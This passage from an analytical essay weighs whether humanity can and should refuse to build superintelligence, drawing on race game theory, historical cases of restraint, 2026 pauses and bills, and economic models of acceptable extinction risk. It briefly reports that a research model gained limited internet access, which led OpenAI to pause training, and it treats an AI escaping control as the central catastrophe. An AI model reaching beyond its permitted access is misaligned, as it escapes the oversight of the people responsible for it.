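| 12 points | Building: +2. Refusing: 0 | Building: −4. Refusing: −10 | Both build and end at −4 |
| 24 points | Building: +14. Refusing: 0 | Building: +2. Refusing: −10 | Both build and end at +2 |

With a prize of 4 points, neither developer wants to build unless it fears that the other will. Inspections could remove that fear by showing each side that the other has stopped. A prize of 12 points creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had refused. Inspections alone wouldn't help, but a penalty of 3 points for building would make mutual refusal stable as long as each side trusted the other. With a prize of 24 points, both developers prefer the race despite the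 danger, though everyone else shares the risk and may get little of the prize.

A single refusal achieves more if every new superintelligence brings its own 10 percent risk. The developer then halves the total risk by refusing, from about 18 percent to 9 percent. But refusal is less effective when there are more rivals. If each of five rivals has a 63 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is only about 10 percent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call this the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious actor can decide the outcome for everyone.

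### A model of two states in a race

The example above ignores that caution slows a developer down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this slowdown in a model of two states competing to build superintelligence. Each state chooses once whether to pause until development is as safe as possible or to race ahead with standard precautions. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both states, while a state that wins after pausing has no such risk.

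If there is no catastrophe, the winning state gets 1 and the losing state gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the loser gets nothing. In a catastrophe, each state loses C, which can be much larger than 1.

Two equally capable states each have a 50 percent chance of winning if they make the same choice. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance rises to about 82 percent, assuming that there is little uncertainty about the technology. These numbers are enough to work out when a pause can last. Suppose W is 1. If both states pause, each can expect 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival can expect

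0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

This is less than 0.5 when C is above about 1.6, and neither state then gains by breaking a mutual pause. Pausing while the rival races is in a state's interest only when C is above about 8.9. Between those two values, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and each state will do what it expects the other to do. Roussel and colleagues call this "Trust". Below 1.6 both states race ("Preemption"), and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does ("Safe Harmony").

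Those values of C are easier to judge as gambles. A state for which C is 1.6 would accept a 38 percent chance of catastrophe to turn certain defeat into victory, which is an extremely high tolerance for risk. A state for which C is 8.9 would accept about 10 percent. So a government that would refuse the odds in the plane story, even to avoid losing to a rival, should pause in this model even if the rival races.

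The model has a fourth outcome, "Subversion", in which one state is well ahead and pauses while the laggard races. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, it prefers to pause once C is above about 1.4, even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. A large lead therefore makes it easier for the leader to pause, but it also makes racing more tempting for the laggard.

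Several assumptions make pausing look better than it may be. In the model, two states that pause still get a safe superintelligence in the end. If they got nothing, C would have to reach about 5.7 before neither wanted to break the pause. Roussel and colleagues also chose the 15 percent risk, basing it partly on the share of researchers who see at least a 10 percent chance of disaster. That share isn't a probability of disaster. A government that put the risk at 1 percent, and still thought racing would give it an 82 percent chance of winning, would break a mutual pause unless C reached about 38.

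Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make pausing harder. They also treat each country as a single decision-maker, although politicians who face an election may care more about the next two years than about the country's survival. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. That affiliation is a reason to check the paper's assumptions, though not to reject its mathematics.

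In the model, racing isn't automatically in a state's interest, and beliefs about second place matter. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, so that the loser still gets something, a mutual pause becomes stable at a C of about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Donald Trump, however, said in September 2026 that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

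### "It will be built anyway"

People who build AI while warning about it often say that somebody will build it even if they don't, so it is better for a careful developer to lead. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also denies that building AI is like rolling dice, with the same chance of disaster whoever builds it. He thinks a developer can make the risks very small by training its models carefully, looking inside them, and holding them back when something seems wrong. A careful company that succeeds can also make its rivals more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them,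 and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices.

There is some evidence for this. When Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, Sam Altman called it a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Whether a careful developer lowers the risk by joining the race depends on how likely a rival is to build without it and how much competition makes both of them hurry. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the careful developer's AI carries a 5 percent risk and a careless rival's carries 15 percent. If the careful developer stays out and the rival has a 90 percent chance of building, the total risk is 13.5 percent. If the careful developer joins and has an even chance of being first, the total falls to 10 percent.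 But if the rival had only a 50 percent chance of building alone, staying out would leave a risk of 7.5 percent, and joining would make things worse. Even with a rival 90 percent likely to build, joining would do harm if competition raised the two developers' risks to 10 and 20 percent, because the total would then be 15 percent.

Amodei acknowledges the tension, writing that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." The evaluation group METR estimated that his company, Anthropic, was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race whose dangers Amodei describes. Karpf thinks nothing about AI's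 future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies can profit from.

The main reply to "it will be built anyway" is that the belief can be self-fulfilling. The rival's 90 percent in the first example partly depends on what the rival expects the developer to do. If a verified refusal would cut the rival's chance of building to 20 percent, refusing would lower the total risk from 10 to 2 percent.

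Rendall and colleagues apply this to the United States and China. They argue that the story of a race to superintelligence comes mostly from Americans, including technology companies that gain from it, and that China's public behaviour doesn't look like an attempt to get there first. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and note that the United States has allowed some sales of powerful chips to China, which would be strange if it were racing China. But if American leaders keep saying there is a race, China may decide it has to join.

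This is a good argument against treating the race as certain, but it doesn't show that China would stop. Critics of a ban often point out that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Alibaba's plan isn't government policy, though, and China's government could change its policy in either direction without saying so.

The claim that "it will be built anyway" is also more plausible when it doesn't specify a deadline. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make a permanent refusal very hard to enforce. But most people who make the claim are defending what their company is doing this year, so they need to show that a rival would build something as dangerous at about the same time.

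### Two cases of restraint and one of failure

In July 1974 a group of scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers around the world to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, in California, agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume, and the main American funder of medical research later made similar rules a condition of its grants.

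Asilomar shows that experts can stop promising work before anyone has died. But the scientists wanted to keep working in a field that depended on public money, so the funder could enforce the rules. Leading AI companies instead raise their money from investors who want them to win. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* makes the same distinction between scientific rivals, who may hold back, and commercial rivals, who rarely do. Its commercial example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 MAX while trying to catch up with Airbus.

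Rival states can cooperate on safety too. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. As Rendall and colleagues explain, neither country wanted the other to lose control of its bombs. Rivals also wouldn't want each other to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country that learns how to control one has a reason to share the method. But the devices made nuclear weapons safer without reducing their number or power. Sharing safety research would likewise help, but it wouldn't require anyone to stop building AI.

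The attempt to prevent the nuclear arms race failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work. The Americans would give up their bombs only after the controls were in place, while the Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first and refused to give up its veto over punishments. The talks collapsed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

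An agreement on AI would face the same questions about who stops first and who inspects, and inspection would be more difficult because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. But the incentives are better in one respect, because a superintelligence that escapes control would threaten the country that built it, whereas a working bomb threatened that country's enemies. Stalin could gain security from a bomb even if he trusted nobody, but a leader who believes the 10 percent figure can't gain security from superintelligence in the same way.

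### Pauses and declarations in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. In the summer it paused training of its model GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says training has resumed without live internet access. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra during the second pause because its researchers were worried about safety.

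These pauses show that a company in a race can stop. But they lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI decided for itself when to start again.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Critics cited that decision in a November statement calling it "not a safe AI company". But on November 30 Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and for longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei called this a substantial concession, because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 percent that day, so investors don't always punish caution.

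Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. An airplane passenger has no need to make a refusal conditional in this way, but it makes sense for someone whose safety depends on a rival.

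Amodei still thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, and prefers a slower pace. He wants the American government to help companies agree on limits, partly because competition law may forbid them to do so alone. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* says it is unclear whether antitrust officials would allow such a deal.

Governments have produced more proposals than rules:

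- **United States.** The voluntary White House agreement, which six technology executives signed on September 29, calls for internal controls and outside audits, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes no limit on how fast companies may advance.
- **Congress.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules. People who break the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it long odds, and Congress had not passed it by early December. If Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
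- **Paris Call.** On November 9 six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that it has no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.
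- **United Nations and Britain.** On November 23 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 in 2027. Neither call has yet produced an agreement.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar, comes closest to a real refusal, and it shows how hard one is to write. It defines superintelligence to include AI that can match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This is a much lower bar than greatly exceeding human ability in almost everything, and it could cover systems that companies already sell. The bill would also bind only the United States, although it would make an international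 ban the aim of American foreign policy.

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, made a small start during a state visit in September, when the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times attacked Amodei's proposal for a slowdown as an attempt to exclude China from "the global AI governance system". That reaction is not irrational, since Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips during the slowdown, and a country that is behind has little reason to accept a pause that would keep it behind.

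### Whether humanity is unable to refuse

Humanity is unable to refuse only if at least one capable developer would go ahead whatever the others did, and nobody could stop it. The evidence from 2026 doesn't show that this is the case. Companies paused while their rivals kept working, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all said development should slow down. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, even selfish states can keep to a pause if they take the danger seriously.

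The evidence supports the weaker claim that humanity has no working procedure for refusing. Nobody has the authority to stop every developer, and governments haven't agreed on what to forbid, how to check, or what to do to a country that cheats. They might fail to agree even if they tried hard, but Amodei's ranking of possible deals suggests where they could begin. He thinks a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest, followed by shared tests before release, and then a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

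Countries can ground an unsafe plane without a world government. China grounded the 737 MAX the day after its second crash, and the United States followed two days later, each under its own laws. Each grounding immediately made that country's own skies safer, so no country had to wait for the others. But a country that halts its AI companies gets much less protection until its rivals do the same, so it needs a way to find out whether they have.

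## How much benefit would justify the risk

Even if all countries could agree to refuse to build superintelligence, they would still have to decide whether refusing was wise. A holiday can't justify a 10 percent risk of death, but AI might cure diseases and make everybody rich. Several people have tried to work out how much risk those benefits would justify.

### Aaronson's Faust parameter

In February 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI, Scott Aaronson wrote *Should GPT exist?*, which defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everybody could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. The name comes from the scholar of German legend who trades his soul to the devil for knowledge. Aaronson wrote that his own Faust parameter "might be as high as 0.02", or 2 percent.

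His questions included what came before the Big Bang, why there is anything at all, and whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is true. He would not want the answers if everyone died immediately afterwards, so he would accept the 2 percent risk only for a 98 percent chance of living with them.

A Faust parameter is the break-even risk for one particular prize. Someone whose parameter is 2 percent must think the answers would make humanity's future about 2 percent more valuable. Even a 2 percent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 160 million lives.

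Some readers took the 2 percent as Aaronson's estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson replied that he had never said so. He then estimated the probability that the race to build generative AI will play a central causal role in human extinction, and his estimate was also about 2 percent. He thought the race was at least about as likely to play a central role in saving humanity. His probability of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century was much higher, because it included nuclear war and the collapse of ecosystems.

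Aaronson's Faust parameter is the risk he would accept, which is separate from his estimate of the actual risk. Somebody who shared his Faust parameter but put the danger at 10 percent should want AI stopped. One of his readers objected on these grounds, arguing that no reasonable estimate could be below 30 percent. Aaronson put both figures at 2 percent, so he would be undecided if knowledge were AI's only benefit. But the Faust parameter leaves out the chance that AI saves humanity, and he favoured continuing "with extreme caution".

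### Jones's rule for when to stop

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked a similar question about wealth. He imagined that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, about five times the American average over the past 150 years, but that each year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. A planner who cares about everybody's welfare chooses how long to run the AI, and once it stops, people keep the standard of living they have reached.

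The planner needs to know how much money a year of life is worth. Jones's 2023 working paper starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers use as the value of a life. A 40-year-old might live another 40 years, which makes each year worth $250,000. Average consumption was around $40,000 a year, so a year of life was worth about six times what a person consumed in a year.

This ratio can be greater than one because the first dollars people spend, on food and shelter, matter far more to them than the last. It measures what people would give up for safety, not whose life matters more. It comes from choices about small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death. Few of them would sell their lives for $10 million, so the figure may be too low for a risk as large as 10 percent.

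Let *g* be the growth rate with AI, *δ* the yearly risk of extinction, and *v* the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. Running the AI for one more year raises consumption in every later year by *g*. It also brings a probability *δ* of losing all those later years, each of which is worth *v*. The planner should therefore continue as long as

δ × v < g

and stop when

v = g/δ

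This rule doesn't depend on the size of the population or the length of the future, because the gain and the loss both apply to every person in every later year.

At a yearly risk of 1 percent, another year of AI raises the average American's consumption by 10 percent, while the risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent, so the planner should go ahead. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, the equivalent loss is 12 percent, which is more than the gain, so the planner should never switch the AI on. The highest yearly risk that justifies starting is 10 divided by 6, or about 1.7 percent.

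As people get richer, they have more to lose and each extra dollar matters less, so *v* rises. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, the planner stops when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which here measures how fast extra consumption loses value.

| Risk aversion | Years of use at 1 percent yearly risk | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction | Years of use at 2 percent yearly risk |
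|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33 percent | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4 percent | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2 percent | 0 |

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life is then 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, measured as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when the logarithm is 4, which means consumption is 55 times today's level. That takes 40 years of 10 percent growth. The chance of surviving 40 years at a 1 percent yearly risk is about 67 percent, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance that everybody dies.

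With risk aversion of 2, the value of a year is 7 times consumption, minus 1. It reaches 10 after four and a half years, when consumption is only 57 percent higher than today.

In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) said there was no way he would take the one-in-three gamble and concluded that logarithmic utility doesn't describe his own preferences.

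The table is more useful for showing how much the decision depends on small differences in the risk estimate. A planner with logarithmic utility runs the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1 percent and refuses to start if it is 2 percent. Jones calls both rates "completely made up", and nobody can measure the danger well enough to tell them apart. We can use the model to work out which beliefs would justify going ahead, but not to check whether those beliefs are true.

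### Why wealth justifies little risk and longer life justifies more

With risk aversion of 2, well-being has a ceiling. If a year of life at today's American standard of living is worth 6 units, doubling consumption raises its value to 6.5, and a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9. Even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7, a sixth more than today.

Somebody who would otherwise stay at today's standard of living could accept a risk of up to 14 percent for that improvement. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would bring some of it anyway, so Jones puts the limit at about 7 percent. A planner with this level of risk aversion would therefore refuse a 10 percent risk of extinction even if the reward were infinite wealth for everyone, starting immediately. Jones said in the talk that he doesn't need another iPhone and would rather have more days to enjoy living in the Bay Area.

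The second half of the paper considers longer life as a benefit of AI. Here the AI carries a single risk of extinction when people first use it, instead of a risk every year. Jones supposes that AI cures enough diseases to halve the yearly chance of death, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which in his model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk the planner would accept.

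| Risk aversion | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 57 percent | 93 percent | 95 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29 percent | 7.1 percent | 30 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent | 2.6 percent | 27 percent |

Medical gains change how much risk the planner would accept far more than the jump from fast growth to infinite consumption does. A tenth television is worth much less than the first, but a healthy year at 90 can be worth nearly as much as one at 40. Because the planner is risking lives to gain more years of life, the upper limit on the value of consumption doesn't cap the benefit.

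A short calculation reproduces most of the result. If a person has a 1 percent chance of dying each year and values each year 1 percent less than the one before, their whole future is worth 50 years at full value. If the chance of dying falls to 0.5 percent, their future is worth 67 such years. By the break-even formula, they should accept a risk of up to 25 percent for the longer life alone. The extra consumption raises that limit by a few percentage points.

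Jones told his audience in San Francisco that this surprised him. He had thought he would accept a risk of perhaps half a percent, but his own preferences seemed to imply that he would accept 25 percent.

His medical assumption is very generous, though. The model gives a person the same chance of dying at every age, but an adult's chance of dying actually doubles roughly every eight years, so halving it at every age would add only about eight years to life expectancy. Someone who expects to live another 40 years would then expect 48, which gives a break-even risk of about 17 percent if every year counts equally. That is still above the 10 percent in the plane story, but it holds only if everybody gets the treatments in time and no safer kind of AI could have found them.

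Giving more weight to the distant future raises the acceptable risk if AI lengthens life and lowers it if AI does not. Jones tests this in a version of the model with infinite consumption and risk aversion of 2. When the planner cares much more about later years, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent with medical gains. Without them, it falls from 7 to 3 percent because a catastrophe would destroy a more valuable future.

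The 91 percent figure depends partly on the model's assumptions about population. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so when fewer people die the population grows faster forever, and the planner counts each additional person as a gain. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of at most 50 percent. Both figures rest on the assumption that longer lives for some people can compensate for the chance that nobody else will ever live, which many people concerned about future generations would reject.

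### A much lower limit from similar mathematics

Growiec and Prettner (2025) use nearly the same method in *The Economics of p(doom)* but reach a much lower limit on acceptable risk. They imagine AI that raises growth to 30 percent a year but might kill everyone as soon as it takes over. With risk aversion of 1.5, which they consider realistic, their planner would accept a risk of no more than 0.28 percent, compared with 45 percent under logarithmic utility.

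The 0.28 percent comes largely from how they set the value of life. They give a life at bare subsistence a value of zero, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At American incomes, that would mean a person could survive on about a dollar a year. People in the model are therefore so close to the ceiling that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model.

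Using Jones's figure of six in the same calculation, with everything else unchanged, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. A 10 percent risk can therefore be 36 times too high or low enough to accept, depending on one assumption about the value of life. Growiec and Prettner tested many combinations of growth, patience and risk aversion, but their conclusion that almost no extinction risk is acceptable under realistic risk aversion depends on the scale they chose for the value of life.

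Neither model is good evidence for a particular limit, but their shared conclusion is more reliable. If the value of consumption has a ceiling, people who already live well should risk very little to consume more, and faster growth barely changes that. When Growiec and Prettner raise growth in their model from 30 to 40 percent a year, the acceptable risk rises only from 0.28 to 0.30 percent.

### Who would gain and who would bear the risk

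Both models assume that one planner decides for everyone and that everyone is equally rich. Real people differ in how much they could gain from AI, but extinction would kill them all.

Jones's rule suggests that poorer people should accept more danger. With risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to somebody who consumes half as much as the average American. If AI brought them 10 percent growth, they should be willing to start using it at a yearly risk of up to 4 percent. For somebody who consumes twice the average, a year of life is worth 13 years of consumption, and the limit for the same growth is about 0.8 percent. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, only the poorer person would want to use the AI.

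SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* quotes Jones explaining that an extra thousand dollars is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. It could pay for a child's schooling in a poor family, while a rich family might not notice it. People in rich countries who want to stop AI should take this seriously, because they would be refusing it on behalf of people with much more to gain.

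But the trade is this good for the poorer person only if the growth reaches them. If most of the new wealth goes to the owners of AI companies, and the poorer person's consumption grows by only 1 percent a year, their limit falls from 4 percent to 0.4 percent. They would then face the same risk of extinction as the owners for a tenth of the growth Jones assumes. Poor people could also gain a great deal if existing wealth were shared, which would not endanger anyone's life.

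Jones expects that a world in which AI replaces most jobs would be rich enough to make everyone better off. He describes sharing that wealth as a question of political economy, and thinks people are right to worry about it. Growiec and Prettner set inequality aside in their calculations, but point out that even an AI that tried to help humanity might balance people's interests in a way that left many worse off.

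The people making the decisions may also differ from most people in how they weigh the risk. Jones's rule implies that the heads of AI companies should be among the most cautious people, because they are already so rich that more money would hardly improve their lives. Growiec and Prettner think these leaders seem exceptionally willing to accept existential risk, judging by their careers and public statements, and may also feel that competition forces them to. Jones suggested in his talk that fame is part of the reward, since whoever builds safe superintelligence could become the most famous person in history. The model doesn't include fame, which other people wouldn't share.

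Jones's model combines present and future welfare into one total, so a gain for people alive now can make up for the chance that later generations never exist. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that taking their view could lower the acceptable risk.

### Paying to reduce the risk

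A passenger who would accept a dangerous flight for a good enough reason should still want the airline to repair the plane first. Similarly, a planner who would accept a 25 percent risk for longer lives should pay to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, works out how much.

If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP, which was about $85,000. If the danger could come at any time in the next 20 years, the country could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year to remove it.

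Money might not remove the risk, however, so Jones adds assumptions about how well the spending works. In his main example, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction over the next ten years, and no amount of money can eliminate more than half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

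These assumptions are as uncertain as the ones about danger, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending did too little to reduce it. All these results ignore future generations. Giving modest weight to one future generation as large as today's population raises optimal spending in the main example from 15.8 to 29.5 percent.

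Jones compares this with Covid-19, which by his estimate killed about 0.3 percent of the people it threatened, and which led Americans to give up about 4 percent of GDP. He admits there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing AI risk. In the San Francisco talk, Jones guessed that current spending on AI safety was about $1 billion. Even if the right amount is a tenth of what he recommends, current spending is far too low.

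With logarithmic utility and growth of 30 percent a year, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. An economy growing that fast would make up the loss in about seven years, so a planner who is willing to gamble on AI should also be willing to wait several years for a safe version.

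### The benefits so far

The benefits in these models are much larger than anything AI has yet delivered. In his 2025 talk, Jones said that AI had reportedly made programmers 25 percent more productive, and that a model had solved in five minutes an economic problem that had taken him a couple of hours. AI also helps scientists predict the shapes of proteins and look for new drugs. These gains are far smaller than 10 percent growth or a doubled lifespan, and they came from systems that were not superintelligent.

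Past growth is some reason to expect slower growth than the models assume. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, even as electricity, antibiotics and the internet arrived. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user's productivity has risen by a far smaller factor.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that the economic gains from AI depend on "weak links", the steps in a process that hold back all the others. A computer can do a calculation almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. Until AI can do nearly all the steps in a process, improving the ones it can already do brings limited gains.

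Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives two of Jones's examples. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so making it free would help but wouldn't transform living standards. Even if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which is about half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by only 19 percent in one illustrative calculation. If everyone's consumption rose by that much immediately and permanently, and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the break-even risk would be just under 3 percent. That holds with both logarithmic utility and risk aversion of 2, because the two differ much less for small gains than for enormous ones.

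A newer model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti still produces explosive growth, but only after 75 years, according to Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance. Most adults alive today would be dead by then, so on a person-affecting view the explosion could justify very little risk to them. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement over AI's economic effects to weak links, which economists consider a serious constraint. AI researchers and company heads expect large effects within decades or even years, which would make the past 150 years a poor guide.

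Better health could matter more than any of this growth, as Conversable Economist also suggests, and it could arrive sooner if AI speeds up research on cancer and heart disease. In the tables above, medicine was the only benefit that could justify a 10 percent risk for people with risk aversion of 2 or 3. The case for accepting such a risk therefore depends on how many years of life AI would add and how soon, and forecasts of economic growth provide little information about either.

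Weak links may delay AI's benefits and also bring its dangers forward. Jones notes that breaking one link can ruin a whole chain, so a criminal with an AI superhuman only at programming could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In his rule, slower growth lowers *g*, and such attacks could raise *δ*. If AI added one percentage point to growth instead of ten, the average American should refuse to start if the yearly risk were above about 0.17 percent.

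## The dangers that remain without advanced AI

A passenger who refuses to board can go home, where they are unlikely to die that day. If humanity refuses to build superintelligence, people will still die of cancer and old age, and a war or an engineered virus could still destroy civilization. This *background risk*, the danger of death or catastrophe that remains if nobody builds advanced AI, makes refusing less attractive than the analogy suggests.

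People often confuse two background risks, individual death and the end of civilization. Everyone alive today can expect to die, nearly all of them within a century, but their children and grandchildren will carry on. Civilization might also end, leaving nobody to carry on. An AI that cured ageing might do nothing to prevent a nuclear war, so each risk needs its own comparison with the risk from AI.

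### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects to comparing building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because a roulette player can put down the gun and be safe. He thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease who can expect to live for several more months. The patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. An operation brings a much higher risk of dying immediately, but also a chance of many healthy years.

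Bostrom reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, writing that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. At that rate, deaths reach 800 million in about 13 years, the expected number from a 10 percent risk of extinction.

But "everyone dies" means different things in the two slogans. Yudkowsky and Soares mean that everyone dies at about the same time and nobody comes after them, while Bostrom means that people die one by one, as they always have, while humanity continues.

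### The launch-or-never model

Bostrom starts with a simple choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that without it the average person has 40 years left, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, people can expect to live another 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once.

These numbers fit the break-even formula, with 40 as V0 and 1,400 as V1:

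1 − 40/1,400 = 0.97

Launching superintelligence therefore raises life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below about 97 percent. At 97 percent, people have a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years, which averages 42 years, two more than without superintelligence.

The 1,400-year life expectancy is based on the death rate of healthy young adults. In rich countries, between 0.05 and 0.08 percent of healthy people aged 20 to 25 die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. Bostrom supposes that AI-designed medicine keeps everyone's risk at that level as they age. With a yearly risk of 0.07 percent, the average person would live about 1,400 years (1/0.0007). He considers this conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections.

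If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. Bostrom also lets the quality of life improve. If every year after a successful launch were twice as good as a year now, the limit would rise to 67 percent with 20 extra years and would be 50 percent even with none. Doubling the quality of life is a demanding assumption, though, since in Jones's model with risk aversion of 2, infinite wealth made a year of life only a sixth more valuable.

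Bostrom's case against the plane analogy doesn't depend on the 97 percent figure, though that figure has attracted the most attention. For someone with 40 years left to live, about four and a half extra years are enough to justify a 10 percent risk of death. If superintelligence would reliably give everyone that much, and only the length of present people's lives mattered, building it would be the better choice.

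### How likely the long life is

The model assumes that a superintelligence that doesn't kill everyone will cure ageing for everyone, but the treatments could prove impossible, reach only the rich, or arrive after most people now alive have died.

The table below changes that assumption. In each row, a safe launch has some chance of giving people 1,400-year lives and otherwise leaves them with the 40 years they would have had anyway. The last column also uses Bostrom's middle discount rate, which counts each year of life 3 percent less than the year before.

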